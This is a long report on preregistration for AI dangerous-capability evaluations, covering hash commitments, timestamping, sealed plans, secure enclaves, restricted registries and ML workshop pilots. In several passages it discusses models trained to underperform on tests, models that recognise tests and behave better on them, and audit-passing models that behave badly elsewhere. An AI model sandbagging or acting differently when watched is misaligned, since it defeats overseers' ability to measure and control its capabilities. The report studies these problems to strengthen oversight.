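| Confirmatory result: carried over to Grok 4.20 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 6 |

The protocol would thus have blocked about three-quarters of the false effects overall, and it blocked six of seven in the confirmatory test. It still blocked at least 60% when the researcher chose the configuration most likely to carry over. Real effects did carry over to the next model. When the team built diary samples with a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a rerun of the same model did. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days.

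All seven confirmatory cases came from GPT-5.4, which was released just before the registration and was missing from the registration's list of earlier models. This does not change the conclusion, because GPT-5.3, the last model on the list, produced five false effects, and none of them carried over to Grok 4.20.

The low threshold in the diary task matters more. Random guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time. In the published scores, 44 of 184 usable diary results (24%) reached it, so a configuration that had "worked" on one model was barely more likely than any other to work on the next. Many of the false effects may have been luck, and a rerun on fresh diaries could also have shown this. Waiting for a new model without the commitment would not have been enough, because four of the six later models still produced a false effect under at least one configuration.

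This method suits general claims, such as that language models can help novices plan an experiment. Researchers can test such a claim on any eligible model, and if one fails, they can move to a replacement named in advance. Thomas and colleagues would abandon a model if more than half its outputs were unusable, and they advise making the eligibility rule precise enough for an outsider to apply. A rule like this could have helped Gringras and Salahshoor, who registered GPT-5.4 mini to extract information from papers but switched to a DeepSeek model, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token.

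Testing the next model instead of Heron can't show that Heron is safe, because the results apply only to the model tested. Testing Heron as the "next model" under an existing protocol would show that an outside evaluator had not tuned the test to Heron's weaknesses. It would not rule out tuning by the developer, whose staff can use Heron long before release. A configuration settled on older models may also fail to bring out Heron's best performance, so success on the test would be strong evidence of danger, but failure would be weak evidence of safety. The evaluator would still have to search for a better configuration on Heron itself.

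### When a standing protocol wears out

Reusing the same tasks eventually leads to saturation, where models score too high for the test to distinguish them. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a METR (2026) progress report. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after its predecessor. If a developer had set a threshold at 20 hours, the test could not have shown whether the model had crossed it. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, even a set of tasks four times as long as the best model can handle would be saturated in about seven months.

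Saturation matters less for a test with a single cut-off. If Heron's successor breaks into most of the held-out networks, it has clearly crossed the 20% threshold. But the evaluator will need harder tasks for any higher threshold, and changing the tasks makes scores difficult to compare. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizons. METR (2026) did not rerun models from before 2023 when it introduced a new version of its test in January, so it had to combine old and new estimates to compare long-term trends.

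The trend in time horizons is more stable than the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those task times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Since a threshold applies to an individual model, an evaluator that replaces tasks should run at least one earlier model on both the old and new sets, and register how it will convert scores between them.

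A fixed protocol can also become a training target. A developer that expects simulated networks with planted files can train its models on thousands of similar ones. The results may then overstate the danger if the skill does not carry over to real networks. Training a model to refuse or give up on such networks is more worrying, because the score falls while the ability remains. Keeping the tasks secret only partly prevents this, since the model only has to recognise the type of test. The evaluator could include some networks that look quite different but are about as hard, and investigate further if the model does much worse on the familiar kind.

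However, new tasks take a lot of work to build. If a developer released a model every two and a half months and the evaluator retired all 54 held-out networks after each assessment, the evaluator would have to build about 260 a year. Reusing some would save work, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see the tasks during the first test.

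## Hash commitments and sealed test protocols

An evaluator that wants to reuse its test networks can't publish them in a registration. It may also want to hide the decision rule from a developer that could train a model to score just below the rule's threshold. The evaluator can keep the plan secret and publish only the plan's hash, or digital fingerprint. After the test, an authorised checker recomputes the hash from the plan and compares it with the published one.

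### Making a commitment

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. In a demonstration by falsify, the software for a registration format called PRML, a plan's hash begins 9cb2a71b when the threshold is 0.85 and 77559d46 when it is 0.80.

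A hash published in this way is a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that a commitment should be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to different contents. SHA-256 is binding because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, but it isn't hiding if the contents are easy to guess.

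Suppose Heron's evaluator publishes the hash of a one-line file that gives the threshold as a whole percentage between 1% and 100%. The developer can hash all 100 possible lines and see which one matches. Even if a longer plan has ten settings with ten plausible values each, a good graphics card can hash all 10 billion combinations in seconds. The evaluator should therefore add a random 256-bit value to the file. The developer would then have to try about 10⁷⁷ random values for each possible threshold.

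For Heron, the whole procedure would be:

1. Fix the file format. The numbers 0.1 and 0.10 are equal, but they give different hashes, and so does the same text with different line endings. The evaluator can keep an exact copy of the file or use a format that allows only one way to write each plan. The second option is harder than it looks. PRML's author programmed the format in four languages and reports in *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* that each one exposed a different bug in the specification.
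2. Add the random value. The evaluator also adds a hash of each network's files, so that the plan covers the tasks without containing them.
3. Compute the hash of the finished file.
4. Send the hash to an independent timestamping service and wait for the receipt.
5. Run the test.
6. Give the file, including the random value, to the checker, who recomputes the hash, looks up the timestamp and compares the plan with the report.

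If the evaluator hashes each part of the plan separately, using a different random value for each, it can later publish the decision rule while keeping the networks secret.

### Proving the date

A hash alone does not show when someone wrote the file, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) acknowledges about its own eleven hashed plans. An evaluator could write the plan after the test, hash it and claim that it came first. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), which tests a model that writes database queries, the researchers hashed each plan but could date the plans only from their own repository. One plan first appeared there in the same update as its results. The researchers disclosed this and said they would use an external registry in future.

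An outside service can supply a date that the evaluator doesn't control. Under the RFC 3161 standard, a timestamping authority receives the hash but not the plan, adds the time and signs both the hash and the time. A transparency log such as Rekor adds the hash to a public list and returns a proof that the list contains it. OpenTimestamps places the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, where a later block can't be presented as an earlier one.

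Evaluators also have to wait for the timestamp to be confirmed before they start testing. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps for each step of its study, but for three steps the confirming Bitcoin block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. For those steps, readers have to rely on the researchers' own logs for the order of events.

Signed timestamps may also weaken with age. If someone breaks the signature method, they can forge a receipt with an old date. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, so outsiders can't tell whether timestamp signatures are among them. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner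 and colleagues, 2026) sets out how NIST plans to replace signature methods that quantum computers could break. An evaluator can protect an old receipt by timestamping it again with a newer signature method while the old signature is still sound.

### Five sealed plans and one convenient opening

Suppose the evaluator seals five plans for Heron on the same morning. They are identical except for the score at which restrictions apply, which is 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%. Each file has its own random value, so the five hashes look unrelated. Heron then scores 17%. The evaluator opens the plan with the 20% threshold, reports that Heron fell below it, and doesn't mention the other four. The checker finds nothing wrong, because the plan is genuine and was timestamped before the test.

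An evaluator who seals several plans needs to run the test only once, unlike one who repeats the test and reports the lowest score. In Heron's original plan, the evaluator could change the scoring, the treatment of lost runs and the decision rule without running the test again. With two options for each, eight sealed plans would cover every combination.

A numbered log makes the extra plans visible. The registrar gives each commitment the next number in a public sequence and lists its date, evaluator and model. If Heron's entries run from 41 to 45, the evaluator has to open all five to the checker, including any for tests it abandoned. The checker could then apply the strictest of the five plans, so the evaluator would gain nothing by filing the others. Each entry also contains the hash of the one before it. If the registrar deleted entry 43, the later hashes would no longer match the copies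 that other people had saved.

Evaluators can have honest reasons to file more than one plan, such as a new version of the model. The rules can allow this but make each further plan harder to pass. Under Ning and colleagues' protocol, even an unfinished audit uses up part of the error budget. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) analyses a similar budget for AI systems that need recertifying after a withdrawal. One option is to halve the permitted chance of a false pass with each plan, from 2.5% to 1.25% to 0.625%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Ruling out a 10% success rate would then require Heron to fail on all 36 networks under its first plan, all 42 under a second and all 49 under a third.

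Opening every plan, even only to a trusted checker, may expose too many secret tasks. NoCherry, a commitment service, instead randomly selects which items someone must reveal, using the next number from a public source of randomness after they file their commitment. If each of the evaluator's four unused plans had a 50% chance of selection, there would be a 6% chance that none would be selected. If each had a 20% chance, that figure would be 41%.

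Neither method works if the evaluator can file its spare plans with another log or under another name. deVadoss notes that a company can similarly reset an error budget by splitting one deployment into several, unless the enforcer knows which company runs them. A regulator could name a single log in advance and ignore plans filed anywhere else.

The plan should also fix the number of secondary outcomes, so that an evaluator can't keep adding them until one succeeds. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) seals predictions about which topics will grow and fixes each list at twenty, which prevents a forecaster from adding topics in the same way.

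### Lost files, vague plans and unrecorded pilots

An evaluator that loses the plan or its random value can't open the commitment. The checker can't distinguish an honest loss from a refusal to reveal an inconvenient plan, so the rules should treat both as if no plan existed. As with other deviations, a missing plan should weaken only a reassuring conclusion. The evaluator can reduce the risk of loss by leaving an encrypted copy of the plan and random value with one organisation and the key with another.

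Hashing doesn't improve a vague plan, and sealing can make the problem worse because the public can't read the plan and object to it. One remedy is for a reviewer to read the plan before the test, under rules that also specify who else may see it.

An unrecorded pilot is harder to detect. The evaluator could test Heron on Monday, see a score of 17%, seal a plan with a 20% threshold on Tuesday and run the official test on Wednesday. The timestamp would correctly show that the plan came before Wednesday's test. The developer's access records could reveal Monday's runs, but the developer may have no reason to mention them. Requiring the evaluator to file its plan before it gets any access to the model would help more with outside evaluators, but a developer testing its own model has access from the start.

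Researchers can record their pilots openly. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) registered its data, candidate settings and selection criteria on October 1, before the pilot, and its final settings on October 5, before the main test. Its software would run only if it exactly matched the registered version. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) locked a rule 3.4 days before applying it, but after part of the data had been seen, and therefore does not call the rule preregistered in the strong sense.

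### PRML

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) combines several of these steps in free software. A plan has nine required fields: the format version, an identifier, the creation time, the metric, a comparator such as "at least", the threshold, the dataset with its hash, a random seed and the producer. The user locks the file to compute its SHA-256 hash and can send it to a public registry for an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Rekor entry. A sealed option publishes only the hash and the timestamps.

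After the test, the user gives the observed result to the verifier, which returns PASS if the result meets the threshold, FAIL if it doesn't, and TAMPERED if the file no longer matches the recorded hash. In falsify's demonstration, a score of 0.934 passes against a threshold of 0.85. When someone lowers the threshold to 0.80, the verifier returns TAMPERED, although 0.934 would pass either way. The recorded hash has to be stored outside the file. falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Giskard scenario results* warns that the software can't detect tampering if it takes the hash from the file itself.

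None of the nine fields covers the model version, the number of attempts or the token limit. An add-on for Inspect, AISI's testing software, also records the model version and sample size, according to falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*. Heron's evaluator would still need a longer plan for the elicitation effort, and could hash that plan separately.

According to falsify, a PRML receipt shows that the file existed no later than the timestamp, but not that the run came afterwards, that the reported result is true or that the threshold was sensible. Öztürk, who created PRML, adds that someone can register many claims and publish only the favourable ones. A planned field called leaves_total is meant to make this harder, presumably by recording how many claims belong to a set.

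Öztürk wrote all four versions of the software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if different programmers had written them independently. In Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, he seeks funding for an outside reviewer to test, among other things, whether a sealed commitment is binding, meaning that no one could open it as two different plans.

### A locked test of physics reasoning

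*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) applied a similar lock to a test of three frontier models. Each model had to work out the laws of an unfamiliar world from everyday descriptions, state them precisely, make predictions and review its own work. In one world, force was proportional to speed. Another followed Aristotle's physics, and in the third every measurable quantity shrank by 1% a second. Each model made five attempts per world. In each of the first two worlds, 6 of the 15 attempts passed, and none passed in the third.

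Before collecting the data, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts into one file. He wrote its SHA-256 hash into the header and tagged that version in Git. An automatic check recomputed the hash at every update and rejected any mismatch. If he found a flaw after running the test, he kept the old file, created a new version with its own hash and flagged the deviation.

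The check would catch a careless edit, but not one where someone changed the criteria and also updated the hash in the header, because the two would match again. The Git history should reveal the change, but a repository's owner can move tags and choose the dates on commits. *On omitting commits and committing omissions* also points out that Git verifies signatures without ensuring that it has retrieved the right version. An outside timestamp on each file would have made Zhang's lock much stronger.

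Zhang locked five files for the three worlds because two of the worlds had a second round. That round added a paragraph asking the models for the smallest possible set of rules, which raised the scores, and the headline results for both worlds come from it. The paper discloses both rounds. If Zhang had kept the files sealed and mentioned only three, readers could not have detected the omission from the hashes.

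The lock also kept a wrong prediction on record. Zhang had expected the models to fail in the shrinking world mostly by assuming a hidden store of energy, but only one of the eight failures at the first stage was of that kind.

Judges can still misapply fixed criteria. Two AI judges scored every answer, and a registered rule sent their disputes to a human if they disagreed on more than 25% of cases. Disagreement exceeded that limit in all three worlds. In the shrinking world, one judge had to check answers for banned words. In 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts, it either cited a word that wasn't in the answer or flagged one that wasn't banned.

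### Which test ran, and on which model

Zhang's software compared the model name returned with each answer against the registered name, and stopped if they differed. That catches an accidental switch, but the provider supplies the name, so Heron's developer could send the right one while running an older model or a version trained to fail at hacking. A hash of the plan does not detect this, nor does it detect an evaluator running a different test from the one it had registered.

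Detailed logs make it harder to change a plan afterwards and hide the change. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), each log contains the version of the test that produced it, and the researchers published hashes of the logs. To fake the order of events, they would have had to fabricate hours of runs and millions of tokens. However, these safeguards don't identify the model that was tested.

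The developer could commit to the model itself by publishing a hash of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It would then have to show that each answer came from those weights. Balan and colleagues describe doing this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. As of 2025, they knew of no system that could produce such proofs for the whole process from training data to answers.

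In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) instead used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory. The computer's chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses that key to sign a hash of the running software. In this process, called attestation, outsiders can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they expect.

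To run a test, one party starts an enclave, and both the developer and the evaluator check its attestation. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the testing code. Each may redact secret parts of its code if the software can confirm that those parts call only approved functions, which can't send data out. After both approve the test, the enclave runs it and sends the results to the parties they chose beforehand.

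In a pilot published in November 2026, Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from a reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed, and covered hazards including weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a second private set of questions. An earlier pilot in 2024 had used only the much older GPT-2 and five sample questions.

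The newer pilot still required considerable trust in Google. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because the build used private signing keys. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer, and its services signed and verified the attestation.

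Trask and colleagues designed the system to keep secrets, but it could also help with preregistration. If the signed report included hashes of the registered plan, the testing code and the weights, a checker could confirm that all three belonged to the same run. The developer would still have to show that the tested weights were the ones it released. Heron would be harder to test than a model answering questions, because the simulated networks would have to run inside the enclave or connect to it without leaking anything. The pilot used a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many.

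### Sealing the choice of cases

A model that recognises tests can behave better on them, even if the evaluator follows the plan and attestation shows that the right weights were tested. In October 2026, deVadoss proposed hiding the test among real requests. Before the system receives any requests, the auditor randomly chooses which to examine, for instance numbers 12, 87 and 340, and publishes a commitment to the list. The system handles all requests normally. The auditor then judges how it handled the chosen ones and reveals the list.

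deVadoss proves that the failure rate in this sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Because the commitment is hiding, the system can't know which requests count. Because it is binding, the auditor can't swap in other requests after seeing the outcomes.

With a separate test, the chance of a false pass depends on how well the system recognises the test. Suppose a system normally causes harm in 10% of cases, but recognises 80% of test cases and cuts its rate of harm in those by 90%. Its rate of harm on the test is then 10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 2.8%. The chance that it causes no harm in 29 test cases is 44%, compared with 4.7% in a sealed audit.

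The proof assumes that the system acts only on what it has observed and on public information. The auditor must also be able to judge outcomes afterwards, without the system noticing while it is still deciding how to act. If the company that deploys the system controls the judging, it can corrupt the result, and deVadoss's only safeguard is to insist on independent judges. All his evidence comes from simulations.

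The method is also better suited to monitoring a model after release than to assessing its capabilities beforehand. It measures what a model does in ordinary use, where almost nobody asks for help attacking a company network. If one request in a million were for such help, the auditor would have to sample 29 million requests to expect 29 of them. The auditor also couldn't wait for real attacks before deciding whether to allow the release.

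### When the developer has seen the test

Cryptography can confirm a misleading audit score. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) examines schemes in which a developer commits to a model and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that it passes an audit. A developer that knows the audit data in advance can design training data that makes the model pass but behave badly elsewhere. In one attack, a model scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on new data of the same kind, even though the proof was valid and the developer had trained the model honestly on the data it had committed to.

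Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes. Three were vulnerable to the attack, three more would be if auditors used public data, as the papers suggested, and the other three resisted it. Their remedy is to test on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. They also show how to build this into a certification scheme, with a proof that a model that passes will, within a small error, have the certified property on new data from the same source.

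The same attack could hide Heron's abilities if the developer had seen the 54 held-out networks. To prevent this, the evaluator can first commit to its plan and networks, so that it can't choose them to suit the model. The developer then commits to Heron's weights, so that it can't adapt the model to the networks. The evaluator begins the test only after both commitments are made.

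## Restricted registries for hazardous protocols

An evaluator that publishes only a plan's hash still has to decide where to keep the plan and who may read it. One option is a restricted registry, a register of test plans that only approved people can read. Public trial registers are useful because anyone can compare an entry with the published paper. With a restricted registry, only approved readers can make that comparison, so one of them has to do it, and the registry should withhold no more than necessary.

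### Why some plans can't be public

Some preregistration plans would help an attacker. An evaluator may justify its choice of tasks by describing how an attack would unfold and where novices usually get stuck, and the grading key contains the correct answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), warns that test sets on weapons or cyberattacks may include detailed questions and answers about carrying out such attacks. It also advises against publishing everything about jailbreak tests, since attackers could copy the methods that worked.

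A plan can also reveal a model that its developer has not announced. If a public entry listed Heron's test dates, competitors could estimate when the model would launch. This reason for secrecy no longer applies once the model has launched.

Publication also lets developers train models on the test tasks. Even a developer that never looks for the plan may collect it with other web text, and a model trained on that text might later recognise the test. Evaluators sometimes add a unique marker, called a "canary string", to published files to help them detect whether a model has been trained on the text. But ISED notes that it is hard to keep anything public out of training data, and that developers can use published tasks to generate similar ones. It concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large proportion of their tasks. Evaluators still disagree about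 how large that proportion should be.

The evaluator can also use the withheld tasks to check whether the published ones have leaked. Suppose the evaluator builds 64 networks, publishes ten at random and seals the other 54. A later model breaks into six of the published networks but only five of the sealed ones. A gap this large in favour of the published networks would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the evaluator should rely on the results from the sealed ones.

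Private plans can also leak. If an evaluator drafts its plan using a chatbot made by the developer whose model it will test, the developer may receive the plan.

### Sorting a plan by hazard

Carro and colleagues tell evaluators to remove sensitive details before registering a plan, but their examples are team members' names and exact timelines. They leave information hazards and the choice of who should manage registrations outside the scope of PREP-Eval.

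When an evaluator can't release a dataset, ISED recommends explaining how it was made and validated, and perhaps including invented examples. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. In a registry, developers should get those details only after the test.

The table applies this sorting to Heron's cyber assessment and to an invented biological one, in which Heron answers 200 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

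| Part of the plan | Cyber: 54 simulated networks | Biological: 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public | Public in general terms; exact topics restricted |
| Number of tests, dates | Public | Public |
| Model | Code name until launch | Code name until launch |
| Elicitation effort | Public: 20 engineer-days, 100 million tokens per attempt | Public: staff time, attempts and tools; jailbreak prompts restricted |
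| Decision rule | Public: restrictions apply unless the evaluator rules out a 10% success rate | Public: restrictions apply unless Heron scores clearly below the average specialist |
| Tasks and grading key | Restricted until the evaluator retires the networks | Restricted indefinitely |
| Threat details | Mostly public, except for unpatched flaws | Mostly restricted |

Most of the cyber plan's restricted parts are secret only to keep the test fair, so the evaluator can publish them once it stops using the test networks. If a network contains a flaw that real companies have not yet patched, the evaluator has to keep that part sealed for longer.

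The biological plan is harder to publish safely because even its scope can be hazardous. A list of topics, with the number of questions on each, could show which steps specialists consider most difficult. The label "laboratory troubleshooting" is safe to publish but vague, so someone with access to the sealed version has to confirm that it is specific. Details that are harmless alone can also be hazardous in combination. The names of the specialists who wrote the questions might reveal the topics, so the evaluator could instead publish how many specialists there were and their qualifications.

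Hiding the decision rule from Heron's developer would achieve little, because the developer has to accept the rule before testing starts.

Concern about hazards can't explain most of the gaps in current reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results, mostly from ordinary benchmarks. It found no reported maximum number of tokens for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, although publishing that limit would give an attacker no useful help.

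Their reporting checklist allows for secret plans. It includes items for hashes of private preregistrations, the evaluators' secrecy controls, and how they balance openness against the risk of misuse. Other items cover whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and what legal or strategic reasons limited publication. The Evaluation Cards platform has only a field for a link to a preregistration, but an evaluator with a private plan could link to a public index entry that describes it.

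### Who should hold the plan

| Custodian | Who can read the plan | Who can change it | After a disputed result | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Its staff and anyone it chooses | Its staff, though a published hash would expose a change | It decides what to show | It is defending its own work, and may need the developer's fees or future access |
| Escrow agent | Nobody until the agreed conditions are met | Nobody alone, but its clients may agree to withdraw the plan | It releases the plan to a named checker | Its clients pay it |
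| Government institute | Security-cleared staff, perhaps partner institutes | The evaluator, through dated amendments | It compares the plan with the report | It may have run the test, and often relies on developers' cooperation |
| Regulator | Its inspectors | The evaluator, through dated amendments | It can demand records or a new test if the law allows | A fault may discredit its own earlier decision |

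Escrow means depositing a document with a third party that releases it only under agreed conditions. The third party can hold an encrypted file without the key to read it, which limits leaks. But if only the evaluator and the developer sign the contract, they can cancel it together. Heron's evaluator and developer might both prefer a reassuring report to a dispute. The contract should therefore give someone else, such as a regulator, a right to obtain the plan that the other two can't revoke.

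ISED considers impartial third parties, including the government institutes in the international measurement network, well suited to keep held-out test data. An institute may also employ specialists who can understand a biological plan, while a commercial escrow agent probably does not. However, AISI and its US counterpart run tests themselves. If AISI held the only copy of its own plan, it would have the same conflict of interest as any other evaluator that did so. Another country's institute could hold a copy if both governments allowed it to see the material. A government may also have a conflict of interest if it wants its AI companies to succeed or its agencies to use the capability.

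A regulator has more power to settle a dispute but may not use it, as the FDA's unpaid fines show. Still, Turner and colleagues were eventually able to use the FDA's files on antidepressants to count the trials that companies had left unpublished. A regulator that holds AI test plans should likewise let outside researchers see the full list, even if they can't read every plan.

An escrow agent is probably enough for Heron's cyber plan, because most of it needs to stay secret only briefly. A government institute that did not run the test is a better choice for the biological plan, because whoever checks that plan will need clearance and expertise. In either case, the evaluator should not hold the only copy.

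### NIST's blind-data tests

The US government already runs a related registry, though it keeps test data secret rather than plans. In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation program. According to NIST (2026), data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment. Model providers see their models' scores but not the data. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive material that is not classified.

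Much of the rest is public. For each test, NIST's *AITE Overview* links to a test plan and lists the number of trials and the metric. The genome test, for example, has 10,000 trials and is scored by average error rate. NIST also posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. A developer therefore can't submit several versions and reveal only the most convenient score, as developers could on Chatbot Arena.

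The program is voluntary, and none of its first three tests measures a dangerous capability. They cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), checking variants in human genomes, and recognizing public safety events in images. The program launched with results from one model. A similar program for dangerous capabilities would have to persuade developers either to hand over models without safeguards or to give the custodian control of the computers that run them. It would also need a rule against testing a company's model on data that company supplied.

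### Can a hidden registry hide selective reporting?

Goldacre and colleagues could catch outcome switching in clinical trials because they had access to the trials' plans. People without access to a restricted registry could not make the same check. An evaluator might register several plans, report only the most convenient one and describe it as "independently registered". Readers might then trust the report more than if the evaluator had registered nothing.

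A public index, built on the numbered log of hash commitments, would expose any extra plans. Besides the serial number, date and hash, Heron's entry could list the subject, the number of tests, the effort, the decision rule, the custodian and the current status. But readers still could not tell whether the report matched the sealed tasks, or whether the evaluator had run a test without filing a plan.

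Cleared reviewers could read the plan, its amendments and the final report, then publish a finding that the evaluator followed the plan, departed from it or supplied too little information to tell. The workload looks manageable. Goldacre's team needed one to seven hours to check each trial. At that rate, one person could check 40 plans a year in at most 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Capability assessments may take longer to check, especially if the reviewer has to read logs.

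The reviewers need the right to publish an unfavourable finding without the developer's permission. METR did not have that right when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. There may also be few people with the necessary skills and clearance who have never worked for a developer. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationships with developers, and a registry could ask the same of its reviewers.

The index should also list tests that the evaluator abandoned and plans that it never opened. Otherwise, an evaluator could stop a test when the model started to succeed, then file a new plan. The US trial register has a field for why a study stopped. EU authorities publish even initial trial applications that they refused, according to the European Medicines Agency's presentation *CTIS Bitesize Talk*. Heron's entry might state that the evaluator stopped after 11 of 54 networks because the developer withdrew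 the model. The evaluator would give those 11 results to the custodian. The stated reason could be false, but three abandoned cyber tests followed by a reassuring one would give a regulator grounds to investigate.

With these rules, the public still has to trust a restricted registry's reviewers. But the registry could catch more selective reporting than a public register that nobody checks, because reviewers would have to read every plan. Like a hash, it can't reveal an unregistered test unless someone checks the developer's access records.

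### When to open a sealed plan

Clinical trial registers already delay publishing some registrations. Under the current US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a drug trial's registration becomes public within 30 days of submission. Unless the sponsor agrees to earlier publication, the registration of a trial of an unapproved medical device stays hidden until the FDA approves or clears the device, which may never happen.

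The sponsor still has to submit results. It can extend the usual one-year deadline by certifying that it is seeking approval or may do so later, but only up to two years from the certification. Since it must certify before the original deadline, results are ordinarily due no later than three years after the last measurement of the primary outcome. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new use can't delay only its bad results, because if it delays one trial, it must file the same certification for every other trial of that use in the application.

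The EU used to let clinical trial sponsors defer publication of some data and documents for up to seven years after a trial ended, according to EMA's *Revised transparency rules for the EU Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)*. Cooley's *EMA Adopts Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) reports that sponsors had to weigh deferrals against redacting confidential passages, and that a 2023 public consultation found the system complex in practice. EMA abolished the deferrals and focused on publishing standard data fields and key documents. The new rules came out on June 18, 2024, along with a new public portal, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The timing of publication now depends on the trial's type, its phase and the participants' age, so sponsors no longer choose the delay.

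Academic registries also allow embargoes. According to Carro and colleagues, plans on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, stay hidden until the researchers choose to release them. This protects researchers' ideas from competitors, but an evaluator with the same discretion could keep an embarrassing plan hidden.

Even a three-year delay would be too long for most AI tests, since developers may replace a model within months. Tying publication to the model's launch would work better, but some models never launch, so a registry could review Heron's plan at launch or six months after filing, whichever came first. The custodian would then publish every part that no longer needed protection, such as the model's name and any retired networks, and give a reason and the next review date for anything still sealed. The biological questions might never become public, but their entry would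 still show who held them and whether a reviewer had compared them with the report.

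## Preregistration experiments at machine learning venues

A restricted registry works only if someone reads each plan before the test and compares it with the report afterwards. Machine learning researchers tried this kind of review on ordinary research in three workshops between 2019 and 2021, and several software engineering conferences now offer it. These workshops and conferences give some idea of how long the reviews take and how often researchers finish what they planned.

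### Three workshops

A typical machine learning paper presents a new method and shows that it outscores earlier ones on a public benchmark. The workshops' organisers thought that reviewers cared too much about those scores. Authors left out experiments that had failed, and other groups wasted time repeating them. The organisers therefore asked authors to submit papers without results, and reviewers decided whether to accept each one before anyone ran the experiments. The organisers called this preregistration, though most researchers would call it a registered report.

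The first trial took place at ICCV, a computer vision conference. The call for papers, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues' *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (2019), gave authors until July 20 to submit a plan and, if it was accepted, from August 10 to October 26 to run their experiments. Reviewers judged whether the plan could prove or disprove its hypotheses. The trial was small, with five papers in the official list, CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019), and seven in the bibliography VisionBib.

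A larger pilot followed at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) announced it as *The pre-registration experiment*. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 papers with results. They omit proposals that were never completed, so readers can't use them to work out what share of accepted proposals became full papers. Of the eight proposals presented in short talks at the workshop, seven appear in the proceedings as full papers. The overall completion rate may be lower if the organisers picked the most promising proposals for talks.

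The organisers' website also lists the accepted proposals for the 2021 workshop. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021), reviewers had a week to read proposals of up to five pages, and authors then had a week to respond. The organisers accepted ten proposals and gave the authors until May 2022 to submit results. Reviewers would then check that the authors had made "a good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments.

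Only three of the ten came back as full papers, including Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence's *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The other authors may have given up, run out of time or published elsewhere, which the workshop's rules allowed.

The organisers had promised "a healthy mix of positive and negative results", but it is hard to tell whether they got one. They summarised both kinds of result from earlier years in a talk at the 2021 workshop, but the published abstract, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), gives no figures.

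*The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues) describes the 2020 pilot as successful and mentions several requests to repeat it, but does not explain how the organisers measured success. At least some authors seem to have enjoyed the format. In *ICCV workshop on pre-registration in computer vision*, Hernandez-Garcia, who later helped organise the 2021 workshop, called the talks and discussion in 2019 "really inspiring". However, people who chose to take part are the most likely to praise such a workshop, and seven of the ten proposals accepted for the 2021 workshop produced no paper in its proceedings.

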